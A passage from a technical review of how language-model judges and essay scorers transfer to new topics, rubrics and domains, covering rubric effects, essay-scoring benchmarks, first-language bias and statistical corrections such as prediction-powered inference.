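| Student essays | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.202 |
| Harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.436 | 0.235 | 0.469 |
| Biology questions | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| Ordering DNA | 0.038 | 0.133 | 0.086 | 0.188 |

The plain rubric was best or nearly best on all four, so the same approach worked in quite different domains without training, although the rubric and the experts changed with each domain. On the essays, GPT-4.1 with the plain rubric was also more accurate than a small group of non-expert graders.

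Tuning the prompt is a small example of dataset shift, because the tuning answers were machine-written and some of the test texts were not. On the student essays, tuning raised GPT-4o's error from 0.119 to 0.333. Dev and colleagues suggest that the method overfitted to the machine-written answers.

Rewriting the rubric for harmful requests to clarify its criterion also appeared to have a large effect, but the new wording may have made the task unworkable. Four of the five models had errors of 0.436 or 0.437 with it, and models that differ in ability would hardly ever agree so closely unless they were giving nearly every answer the same score. This result is therefore weak evidence of how judges respond to a sensible rewording.

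Rubric-trained judges had larger errors than general models in this comparison. On harmful requests, the original Prometheus had an error of 0.346, while general models with the plain rubric had errors of 0.098 to 0.146. On the essays, Prometheus 2 had an error of 0.286, while the general models had errors of 0.119 to 0.136. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the older and weaker language models that Prometheus was built on. A fair test of rubric training would compare the same model before and after training, as Lim and colleagues did.

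### When judges depart from the rubric

Putting a rubric in the prompt does not ensure that a judge's verdict follows from it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests from Chatbot Arena. The judge compares two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gives an overall verdict. The researchers tried to predict the verdict from the judge's own scores on the five criteria:

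overall = β₀ + β₁·correctness + β₂·completeness + … + β₅·style + remainder

They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores. If the verdict follows consistently from the criteria, the remainder should be small. The remainder accounted for 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, 45% in GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 52% in those of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 71% with written reasoning and about 90% without.

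Some of this variation may be legitimate. Judges were told to consider how much each criterion mattered for the type of request, and correctness should matter more for a maths problem than for a birthday poem. A single set of weights would therefore fail to predict the verdicts of even a judge that followed the instructions. But this is less likely to explain a remainder as large as 90%.

Feuer and colleagues also found correlations above 0.93 between scores on most pairs of criteria. Some correlation is expected because good answers are often good in several ways, but extra detail should usually make an answer more complete and less concise. Correlations this high suggest that the judges based all five scores on one general impression. If style affects that impression, it will still affect the correctness score even when the rubric lists style as a separate criterion.

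*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) ran a more controlled experiment without the texts. It gave judges pass-or-fail marks on five criteria and a strict rule for combining them. An answer could win only if it did at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. If answer A passed four criteria and answer B passed only the fifth, neither should win. Judges still picked a winner in many such cases, and 577 of these choices stayed the same when the order of the answers changed. In all 577, the judge chose the answer that passed more criteria.

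The judges in that experiment could not have misread an answer or reacted to its style, so the error was in applying the rule. The failure was also systematic, so running the judge again would not fix it. If a school wanted any factual error to rule out a top grade, its judge could still let good organisation make up for the error.

Human graders sometimes depart from the rubric that the judge follows. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges came closest to human labels when a rubric described something visible in the text. They did worse when a grade's meaning seemed to depend on a convention among the graders, such as comparing an essay with those of other language learners. The judges' reluctance to give top marks could also explain part of the difference. But if the graders use unwritten conventions, the rubric is only part of the criterion. Training a judge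 to follow the written rubric more literally will not teach it those conventions, though training on the graders' labels may.

### Choosing a rubric that measures more than style

Fixing the rubric can make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare every pair among six answers to the same question. When a judge first wrote a rubric for the question and used it in every comparison, its verdicts changed 16.1% less often when the order of the answers was swapped, and contradictions in the overall ranking fell by 11.0%. They suggest that without a rubric, judges use different standards for different pairs.

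These measures don't use human labels, so a judge that consistently preferred the longest answer would score very well. *SoK* (2026), a review of automated grading of legal answers, likewise notes that a poor rubric can cause the same error on every script, making the grades consistent but wrong. It recommends that an expert review any rubric that a model has drafted.

The difference between a good rubric and a poor one can be large. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the open model GPT-OSS-120B with several kinds of rubric on RubricBench, a set of answer pairs chosen so that superficial features often mislead judges.

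| Rubric given to GPT-OSS-120B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Written by the model itself | 59.0% |
| Chosen by Sun and colleagues' method | 82.8% |
| Written by people | 83.1% |

A rubric written by people raised accuracy by almost 28 points, while one written by the model itself raised it by less than 4. The judge and the answers were the same each time, so the rubric accounts for the difference. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with its own rubrics (60.3%) than with none (61.1%). Sun and colleagues argue that models tend to list qualities that both answers have, such as clarity and completeness, while people write criteria that separate the answers, such as whether a particular safety warning is present.

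Their method learns criteria of that kind from existing preferences. For each pair of answers, a language model suggests what distinguishes the preferred one, and the suggestions go into a shared bank. The system then learns which criteria are relevant to which questions and how much each should count:

lead of A over B = Σ (relevance of criterion × its weight × how far A beats B on it)

After each round, the system finds the answer pairs it still gets wrong or only just gets right. For each pair's question, a language model writes a new answer that looks plausible but is worse in some important respect. A criterion that rewards only polish will not separate this answer from the better one, so it should lose weight. The system also deletes criteria that are no longer useful. To judge new answers, it first picks six criteria using only the question.

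Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) test each criterion more directly in *Rubrics on Trial*. They generate a good answer that violates the criterion, edit it to comply, and compare the two versions. Suppose a proposed criterion requires travel advice to use headings. If adding headings to good advice does not improve it, the criterion is unnecessary. This is a rewriting test applied to the rubric instead of the judge, and it has a similar weakness. If the model that compares the two versions is biased toward headings, it will approve the criterion even when headings do not improve the advice.

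Sun and colleagues' method has a related limitation, because it learns from human preferences and could adopt any stylistic taste they contain. Its success on RubricBench suggests that this was not a serious problem there. The result is also some evidence of transfer, because the criteria were learned from a different dataset, HelpSteer3, which covers general requests, code, science and several languages. In four of RubricBench's five domains, the learned criteria came within about 3 points of the accuracy of human-written rubrics or exceeded it. The exception was safety, which is not one of HelpSteer3's named categories. The learned criteria reached 83.8% there and human rubrics 92.5%, a difference of about seven pairs, since safety seems to have only about 80. The learned criteria were still far more accurate on safety than the judge's own rubrics, which scored 48.8%.

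## What has essay scoring shown about transfer between topics and rubrics?

Schools often set new essay topics, and grading hundreds of essays by hand for each one would remove much of the benefit of automated scoring. For over a decade, researchers have therefore tested whether an essay scorer trained on some topics works on others. They usually call a topic a "prompt" and this problem "cross-prompt scoring".

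Most of these studies use essays from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 competition. The collection has about 13,000 essays by American students in grades 7 to 10, on eight topics. Two topics ask for an argument, two for a narrative, and four for a response to a text. An extension called ASAP++ adds marks for traits such as organisation and word choice. In the standard test, researchers train a scorer on seven topics and test it on the eighth, then repeat this for each topic.

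This design often changes more than the topic. In *ICLE++*, Li and Ng (2026) call it strange to train a scorer mostly on other genres, which have different rubrics, and then test it on narratives.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

The usual measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

QWK = 1 − D_actual/D_random

D_actual is the average squared difference between the evaluator's scores and the human scores. D_random is the same average we would expect if we randomly shuffled the evaluator's scores among the essays. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than shuffling would give.

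The teacher gave four essays the grades 2, 3, 4 and 5. An evaluator that gives them 3, 4, 5 and 6 has a D_actual of 1 and a D_random of 3.5, so its QWK is 0.71. An evaluator that gives them 2, 3, 5 and 4 has a D_actual of 0.5 and a D_random of 2.5, so its QWK is 0.80. The second evaluator therefore has the higher QWK, even though the first ranked the essays perfectly.

QWK also depends on how much the essays vary in quality. If the teacher's grades are 3, 3, 4 and 4 and an evaluator gives 3, 4, 4 and 3, D_actual is 0.5 again, but D_random is also 0.5, so QWK is 0. An evaluator's QWK can therefore fall on a new topic just because the essays on that topic are closer in quality.

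### Features that do not depend on the topic

A scorer trained on essays about banning cars might learn that good essays contain the word "emissions", which doesn't help it score essays about school uniforms. *Prompt Agnostic Essay Scorer* (2020) replaced the words with their parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and added hand-designed features that apply to any topic.

*Towards Prompt Generalization* (Do, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives its scorer extra information about grammar, because a missing article is a mistake on any topic. A separate model corrects each essay and tags the corrections, and the scorer takes both versions as input. This raised QWK, averaged over topics and traits, from 0.566 to 0.575.

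Combining the grammar method with parts of an earlier scorer, ProTACT, gave 0.597, but ProTACT alone had reached 0.592. Scores on a single topic typically varied by about 0.02 between runs, so the extra 0.005 may be due to chance. Do and colleagues emphasise the gain on topic 7, the hardest, where QWK rose from 0.446 to 0.469. On topic 8, the other narrative topic, QWK fell from 0.541 to 0.498.

### Domain-adversarial training

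Developers can also train a network to find topic-independent features by itself. In domain-adversarial training, one part of the network turns an essay into a list of numbers, and a scorer predicts the grade from them. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the essay's topic from the same numbers. The discriminator learns to reduce its own error, L_topic, while the part that produces the numbers learns to minimise:

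L_score − λ × L_topic

L_score is the grading error, and λ controls how much weight training puts on defeating the discriminator. If this works, the numbers still predict the grade but no longer reveal the topic.

The method can fail when essay quality differs between topics. Suppose the essays on one topic were all written by older students and were better as a result. The discriminator could then predict the topic from the quality of the writing, and preventing this would require removing information about quality. Hiding the topic only among essays with the same grade would avoid this problem, but developers do not know the grades of essays on a new topic.

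Hiding the topic completely also makes it impossible to judge whether an essay stays on topic. *Adversarial Topic-aware Prompt-tuning for Cross-topic Automated Essay Scoring* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates information shared across topics from information specific to each one. Its method, ATOP, leaves the language model BERT unchanged and places 16 trainable vectors in front of each essay. Eight are the same for every topic, and only these are trained against the discriminator. The other eight are specific to the essay's topic.

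ATOP needs essays on the new topic but not their grades. It estimates each essay's level, from poor to excellent, by averaging the model's predictions for the most similar essays on that topic, and then trains on these estimates. A school could use this method only after its students had handed in their essays.

ATOP's average QWK was 0.594, compared with 0.575 without adversarial training and 0.584 without the topic-specific vectors. Adversarial training raised QWK for organisation from 0.485 to 0.531 but slightly lowered it for keeping to the topic, from 0.625 to 0.618, as one would expect if the training removes information about the topic.

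Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 0.019 over the best earlier method in their comparison, but they left out ProTACT, which had already scored 0.592. The improvement over earlier work is therefore closer to 0.002.

The table groups the published results by genre. Each figure is an average over topics and traits.

| Method | Arguments (2 topics) | Responses to a text (4 topics) | Narratives (2 topics) | All topics |
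|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of BERT | 0.544 | 0.567 | 0.246 | 0.481 |
| *Prompt Agnostic Essay Scorer* | 0.564 | 0.590 | 0.402 | 0.536 |
| ProTACT | 0.617 | 0.628 | 0.494 | 0.592 |
| ATOP | 0.613 | 0.632 | 0.501 | 0.594 |
| Grammar-aware scoring with ProTACT's parts | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.484 | 0.597 |

The specialised methods are much better than ordinary fine-tuning, but the last three score almost the same. They all do worst on narratives and score well on arguments, although for both genres the training data include only one other topic of the same genre. This may be because arguments have more in common with responses to a text than narratives do.

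Researchers have tried other ways to separate topic from quality. *Improving Prompt Generalization for Cross-prompt Essay Trait Scoring from the Scoring-invariance Perspective* trains a scorer to use features that reflect quality, instead of features that stay the same across topics. In *MAPLE*, Albatarni, Bashendy and colleagues (2026) use meta-learning, which aims to teach a model to adapt to new tasks. They report the best results so far on two other essay collections, ELLIPSE in English and LAILA in Arabic.

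### When length no longer reveals the grade

A method can do well on every ASAP topic by relying on a shortcut that works on all of them, most obviously length. The number of different words in an ASAP essay correlates with its grade at 0.69, probably because students wrote under time limits and the better ones wrote more.

Li and Ng built ICLE++, a collection in which essay length is much less useful for predicting the grade. It has 1,006 persuasive essays on ten topics by university students learning English. Most are between 500 and 600 words long. Li and Ng calculated 86 topic-independent features that an earlier scorer, PMAES, uses, and none had a correlation above 0.31 with the grade.

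Li and Ng then trained and tested several scorers on each collection separately. On unseen topics, PMAES had a QWK of 0.599 on ASAP but only 0.251 on ICLE++. Two human graders agreed with a QWK of 0.805 on ICLE++, so noisy grades do not explain the low score.

When the training and test essays were on the same topics, the best scorer had a QWK of only 0.399 on ICLE++, compared with 0.763 on ASAP, so new topics were not the main problem either. The smaller amount of training data may be part of the reason, since ICLE++ has less than a tenth as many essays as ASAP. But the results suggest that much of the apparent success on ASAP's unseen topics depended on essay length. Li and Ng (2026) also point out in *Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring of Multiple Traits* that there has been little analysis of why the best cross-topic scorers work.

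### Reading scores from a model's activations

The scorers above learn how to represent an essay from graded examples. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether general language models already represent essay quality in their activations, the numbers they calculate while processing text. They gave a model the topic, an essay and an instruction to evaluate a trait such as organisation. They then recorded the output of each attention head, a small component of the model, at the end of the text.

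Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, and each outputs 128 numbers, a₁ to a₁₂₈. For each head, the researchers trained a linear probe, which predicts the score as a weighted sum:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₂₈a₁₂₈

They fitted the weights on seven ASAP topics and tested them on the eighth. The language model itself did not change.

The best heads of Qwen3-8B averaged a QWK of 0.654, compared with 0.597 for the best earlier method. But the researchers picked those heads by their results on the test topic, so some of the lead is luck, and they do not claim to have beaten the earlier methods. A school with a new topic would have no graded essays to pick heads with. The ASAP essays have also been public since 2012, so the language models may have seen them in training.

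With the same method of picking heads, Llama 2's average QWK fell from 0.652 with the full input to 0.576 without the topic, 0.541 without the instruction and 0.527 with only the essay. Naming the quality to evaluate therefore seems to change how a model represents an essay, even if the model hasn't been trained to follow a rubric.

Probes that could also learn nonlinear patterns did worse, averaging 0.587 for Llama 2. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that models represent essay quality linearly. The more flexible probes could also have done worse because they overfitted to the seven training topics.

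### From two topics to eight on the TOEFL

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, July 2026) tested a model on new topics while keeping almost everything else the same. The model was a version of Gemma 3 27B trained on 480 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Those essays covered two topics and came with the official rubric. Gayed then ran the model on 12,100 TOEFL essays on eight other topics, written by speakers of 11 languages.

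The public data give only a low, medium or high band for each essay, so Gayed converted the model's scores to the same bands. The model matched the human band for 77.8% of essays and was two bands off on only two essays. Labeling every essay medium would have matched 54.3% of the human bands. The mean squared difference between the model's bands and the human bands was 0.223, compared with 0.748 expected by chance, which gives a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.702.

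QWK ranged only from 0.677 to 0.730 across the eight topics. It was about the same on the two topics most like the training topics (0.716) as on the other six (0.698). The study does not include a model trained on the eight test topics, so it cannot show exactly how much the change of topic reduced accuracy. Gayed cites an earlier study in which models trained on 3,192 essays from the same collection had a QWK of 0.81. This suggests a loss of up to about 0.11, but part of that could be due to having fewer training essays.

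### Results by first language

Accuracy varied much more with the writer's first language than with the topic.

| First language | QWK | Overall match | Match on medium essays | Match on high essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.531 | 76.5% | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| Spanish | 0.671 | 77.5% | 84.2% | 75.1% |
| Turkish | 0.706 | 79.8% | 86.7% | 74.4% |
| Korean | 0.703 | 79.2% | 88.5% | 57.7% |
| Japanese | 0.679 | 79.1% | 91.9% | 51.6% |

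QWK is low for German speakers mostly because their scores vary little. QWK compares the differences between human and predicted scores with the differences expected if the scores were shuffled. Only 1.4% of German speakers' essays were in the low band, so shuffling would produce smaller differences, and the same errors reduce QWK more. If their scores had varied as much as Turkish speakers' scores, the same number of errors would have given a QWK of about 0.66.

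More worryingly, the model scored essays by speakers of European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on average than essays by speakers of East Asian languages, even when human graders had put them in the same band. As a result, it put almost half of the high-band essays by Japanese speakers in the medium band, compared with 27% of all high-band essays.

The model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. The training data had 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, so the number of training essays from each group does not explain the difference.

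Gayed suggests two reasons. The bands are wide, so European writers' essays may really have been better than others in the same band. Or the model may have responded to features of a writer's first language that are not in the rubric.

In Gayed's figures, a group's advantage closely follows the share of its essays in the high band (a rank correlation of 0.96). Hindi speakers, with 58% of their essays in the high band, had one of the largest advantages, while Italian speakers, with 28%, had none. The advantage therefore seems to follow a group's proficiency more than whether it is European or East Asian.

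This could happen if groups with more high-scoring essays also wrote better essays within each score band. It could also happen if the model used signs of a writer's first language as a proxy for quality, which would be unfair to strong writers from lower-scoring groups. Finer-grained human scores would help distinguish the two explanations.

Training on several topics does not necessarily make essay scorers less fair. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024) found in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* that scorers built for one topic were usually more accurate than cross-topic scorers but often more biased with respect to students' economic status.

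### New rubrics, with and without new essays

Rubric-trained judges have to handle new criteria as well as new texts. In *When Rubrics Change*, Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They used 500 argumentative essays by American students, each graded from 0 to 4 under six rubrics for critical thinking. The rubrics cover three skills, including argument generation, with two rubrics for each.

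The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the four rubrics for two skills and tested it on the two rubrics for the third, repeating this for each skill. In the hardest version, the test essays were also new. In another, the model had already seen the test essays in training, with their grades under the other four rubrics, so only the test rubrics were new.

The main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each grade. A judge that gives nearly every essay the most common grade therefore scores badly.

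| Judge | Test essays | Exact match | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | New | 37.2% | 0.222 |
| Llama trained on other rubrics | New | 39.9% | 0.353 |
| Llama trained on other rubrics and traits | New | 43.6% | 0.403 |
| Llama trained on other rubrics | Seen under other rubrics | 47.0% | 0.431 |
| GPT-5-mini, no extra training | New | 49.2% | 0.410 |
| GPT-5, no extra training | New | 53.2% | 0.450 |

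Training on other rubrics helped considerably, so some of what Llama learned carried over to new criteria. Macro F1 rose by another 0.078 when the model had seen the essays before. That gain doesn't isolate the effect of new text, because the model also had about 450 training essays instead of 350. It may also have learned which essays were good in general, and an essay that scores well under four rubrics will often score well under a fifth.

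The cost of the new rubric itself is unknown, because the study did not include a model trained on the test rubrics.

The traits in the table are six simpler properties, such as how clearly an essay states its claim and how well it links evidence to that claim. GPT-4.1 labelled the traits, and Llama learned to predict them along with the grade. This method was the best of four ways of using the traits, two of which lowered macro F1, so the gain of 0.050 may be partly due to chance. When Llama had already seen the essays under other rubrics, predicting the traits did not improve macro F1.

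### Lessons for judging machine-written text

A change of essay topic is a smaller shift than most judges of machine-written text face. The TOEFL essays all came from the same test, with the same genre, rubric and kind of writer. When a company releases a new chatbot, the author changes, and users may also ask it to do new kinds of tasks. The move from arguments to narratives in ASAP is probably closer to that situation, and QWK was much lower there.

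Some of the methods would also work differently on chatbots' answers. Grammar correction is unlikely to help much, because the answers contain few grammatical errors. Domain-adversarial training would be easier in one way, because developers can generate as many unlabelled answers as they like. But if each domain consisted of answers from a different chatbot, preventing the discriminator from identifying the chatbot could mean hiding the difference in quality between strong and weak chatbots.

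The lesson about length also applies to reward models, many of which favour longer answers. Developers should therefore test evaluators on at least one domain like ICLE++, where length is only weakly related to quality. Training on style-altered pairs could reduce the reliance on length, but developers would still need such a domain to check whether it did.

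## How can an evaluator be checked and corrected on a new domain?

With a few hundred human labels from a new domain, a user can measure the error in an evaluator's average score there and correct for it. The user could instead train the evaluator further on those labels, as was done for COMET with extra biomedical judgments, but would then need other labels to test the result. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses a simpler method, which assumes that judges are biased and corrects for the bias statistically.

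### Correcting an average

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 student essays and passes 78% of them. Teachers also grade 200 essays drawn at random from the same pool. The judge passes 80% of those 200 and the teachers pass 69%, so the judge is too lenient by 11 points. Subtracting the difference gives the corrected pass rate:

78% − (80% − 69%) = 67%

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference (PPI). Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive its variance, which gives a 95% margin of error of about:

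1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + s²/m)

Here p is the judge's pass rate on all n essays, m is the number of labelled essays, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the judge's verdict and the teachers'. That difference is 1 when only the judge passes an essay, −1 when only the teachers do, and 0 when they agree. If s is 0.45, the margin is 6.3 points. Almost all of that margin comes from having only 200 labelled essays, so running the judge on another 90,000 would barely reduce it.

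Without the correction, the judge's 78% would seem to have a margin of error of less than one point. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports an experiment in which 95% intervals calculated from raw judge scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions.

The judge adds little in this example. The teachers' grades alone would give 69% with a margin of 6.4 points. A standard deviation of 0.45 would result if the judge alone passed 32 of the 200 essays and the teachers alone passed 10. If those counts were 24 and 2, the margin would fall to 4.8 points. Getting that margin without the judge would take about 350 human labels.

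A refinement called PPI++ gives an inaccurate judge less weight:

estimate = 69% + λ × (78% − 80%)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.54, which gives an estimate of 68% with a margin of 5.7 points.

### What the correction leaves unrepaired

The school cannot tell from the corrected average which essays the judge got wrong. Of the 160 labelled essays that the judge passed, the teachers would have failed 32, and the remaining 9,800 essays probably contain mistakes at a similar rate. The average may also hide differences between groups. If half the essays were stories and half were arguments, a judge that was 22 points too lenient on stories and correct on arguments would still need an overall correction of 11 points. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the average error separately within each tenth of the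 score range, which can reveal errors that cancel out overall.

Recalibration changes individual scores to match how often answers are correct. Of the answers a judge gives an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% should be. Temperature scaling does this by adjusting a single number, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. It doesn't change the order of the texts, so a judge that ranks a bad essay above a good one will still do so afterwards.

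*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested recalibration on 1,176 transfers between eight kinds of task, including maths, summarization and code. Temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task did damage 9% of the time. Platt scaling, a similar method with two adjustable numbers, did damage 34% of the time when fitted to the old task. The comparison is rough, because each transfer had only 24 test answers and the labels came from automatic checks rather than human readers.

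They also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain from unlabelled texts alone without assumptions about the labels. For example, two domains could have identical texts and judge scores, but people might approve of 75% of the texts in one and 25% in the other. A method without labels would report the same probability in both, so it would be off by at least 25 points in one of them.

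### Reusing an old correction

Labelling every new domain is expensive, so developers would like to reuse a correction. The Rogan–Gladen method, borrowed from medical testing, seems to allow this:

corrected rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good texts that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad texts that it fails. If both stay the same in a new domain, the formula works there even when the share of good texts changes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls this kind of assumption mild and realistic.

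Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that it can fail even when two language models answer the same questions. The table compares the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Positive numbers mean Gemma was more accurate.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 points | +4.8 points |
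| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| One Rogan–Gladen correction for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| A separate PPI++ correction for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

On biology, the shared correction put the wrong model ahead by 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The formula's denominator was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. A small denominator magnifies any mismatch, and at 0.09 a one-point error in the judge's pass rate becomes an 11-point error. Separate corrections put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead.

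Landesberg and Narayan recommend a small labelled audit whenever the texts may have changed. If the existing correction to the evaluator's scores still gets the average right, the user keeps it. Otherwise, the user fits a new one or declines to report a figure. In their test on five chatbot configurations, a correction fitted to one configuration worked for three others but produced far too high a score for a deliberately unhelpful one. GPT-5, rather than people, supplied the reference scores. An audit can also miss small errors. With 200 labels and a standard deviation of 0.45, it could easily overlook a shift of 5 points.

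### When the labels do not represent the new domain

PPI assumes that the labelled texts are a random sample of the texts of interest. Suppose 80% of the labelled essays are arguments and 20% are stories, but the school's new essays are half of each. The judge scores arguments 5 points too high and stories 25 points too high. Its average error is 9 points on the labelled essays (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25) but 15 points on the new essays (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 25).

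The fix is to weight each labelled essay by its kind's share of the new domain divided by that kind's share of the labelled set. Arguments get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and stories get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Real texts rarely fall neatly into two groups, so a model has to estimate the weights, and its estimates may be wrong.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine weighting with a second model that predicts the human score:

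estimate = average of μ over new texts + average of α × (human score − μ) over labelled texts

Here μ is the predicted human score and α is the weight. If μ is accurate, the differences in the second term average out to zero, so poor weights do little harm. If the weights are accurate, the second term measures the average error of μ in the new domain and removes it. The method is called "doubly robust" because only one of the two models needs to be accurate. Two moderately accurate models can also be enough, because the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors.

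The method still works only if people give the same scores to the same kinds of text in both domains, once the models have accounted for who the readers are. If the old labels come from crowdworkers who rewarded helpfulness and the new readers are teachers grading arguments, reweighting the old labels won't correct for the difference. The labelled set must also contain some of every kind of text in the new domain, because the method can't give extra weight to stories, for example, if none are labelled.

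Guerdan and colleagues simulated shifts in both texts and readers using two collections of chatbot conversations, PRISM and DICES. The method is designed to give μ an extra input, a rating from a language model told to answer as a reader of a given age, education or other background. For the results below, they simulated the model's ratings by adding controlled errors to the human scores. The weights also accounted for readers who dropped out before giving a rating. The table shows how often each method's 95% interval contained the true average.

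| Method | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the human labels | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI, a more flexible version of PPI++ | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights calculated from two separate models | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 93% | 86% |

The last method was clearly the best, but its 86% is still short of the promised 95%. The other doubly robust version did worse than RePPI on DICES, so how the weights are estimated matters a great deal. For PRISM, GPT-5 generated the ratings used in place of human ones. A user who can still choose which texts to label should sample them at random from the new domain, because then no weights are needed.

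### Can an evaluator signal its own unreliability?

If an evaluator's confidence fell whenever it was likely to be wrong, people could check only its low-confidence verdicts. Sending JudgeLM's less confident verdicts to GPT-4 worked this way. Some researchers now train probes to predict a judge's mistakes from its activations, hoping to find a better signal.

In *Auditing the Judge* (November 2026), Gulati and Wunder had three language models solve maths problems and then judge their own answers. They compared a probe with the judge's own score, which is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked if the answer is correct. When trained on the same dataset, the probe was better at choosing which 5% of answers to review. For Gemma 3 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 5% chosen using the probe included 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 26% for the judge's own score.

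They then moved each probe between GSM8K and MATH, a harder dataset. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Tested on | Judge's own score | Probe from the other dataset | Probe from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.808 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.822 | 0.808 | 0.914 |
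| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.819 | 0.858 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 0.848 | 0.763 | 0.888 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.757 | 0.813 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.696 | 0.595 | 0.865 |

The transferred probe did worse than the one trained on the test dataset in all six cases, and worse than the judge's own score in five. The change of dataset may not be the only cause, because the models' numerical precision and maximum answer length also changed.

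Surface features transferred more reliably than activations. A detector that used only seven of them, including answer length and digit count, lost at most 0.03 in any transfer, but it was usually less accurate than the judge's own score. Gulati and Wunder also tried removing from the activations whatever these features could predict. On MATH, this made the transferred probes much worse, and Llama's fell to 0.448. Removing a shortcut in one domain can therefore make transfer worse, possibly because the relationship between surface features and activations differs in the other domain.

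A month earlier, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had reported in *Will the Judge Flip?* successful transfer for a different kind of probe, one that predicts whether a judge will change its verdict when the two answers swap places. They trained probes for four small judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a collection of correct and incorrect answers, and applied them unchanged to 1,802 pairs from MT-Bench, where AUROC ranged from 0.685 to 0.853.

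Sensitivity to order may transfer better because it depends only on the judge's behaviour, while correctness also depends on the problem. But the two results are closer than they look, since the transferred correctness probes scored between 0.595 and 0.819, which overlaps with the range for the order probes. Gulati and Wunder call their result a failure because better alternatives existed on the new dataset. Shaik and colleagues did not train a probe on MT-Bench for comparison, so their transferred probes may have lost accuracy too.

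Knowing that a verdict is stable is also of limited use, because stable verdicts are often wrong. On JudgeBench, the judges were right on 60–69% of the pairs where the order of the responses didn't change their verdict.

A signal can also transfer in some respects but not others. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes to estimate the chance that a judge's verdict was correct. On JudgeBench, the probes were better calibrated than the confidence the judges stated in words. On the easier RewardBench, the probes' estimates were too low, and stated confidence was better calibrated for all six judges in the main comparison. This may be only weak evidence for stated confidence, since a judge that always claims to be 95% sure will look well calibrated wherever it is right 95% of the time.

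### Holding out whole domains

Developers can look for these failures before release by testing the evaluator on domains kept entirely out of training and calibration. A random split of the texts is not enough, because it puts the same subjects and writers on both sides. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) tests a standard method for question-answering models that produces a set of possible answers and is supposed to include the correct one at a chosen rate. When calibrated on one subject and tested on another, the method fell short of that rate in more than half of the subject pairs.

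The number of domains matters more than the number of texts. Afrin and Shihab's main experiment had 448 transfers but only eight domains and eight judges. They tested whether recalibration was worse when the share of correct answers differed more between two tasks. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. The experiment left this question open because the transfers reused the same few domains.

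Results for each domain are also more useful than an average, because the best choice of judge can vary by domain. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) used a small labelled set to decide which judges to call on each kind of text. On LLMBar, this was 73% accurate, compared with 68% for the best single judge and 67% for a panel of all seven. On votes from Chatbot Arena, one judge did as well as any combination they chose. This method works only if the user can identify the kind of text before calling the judges.

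### Rechecking when the judge changes

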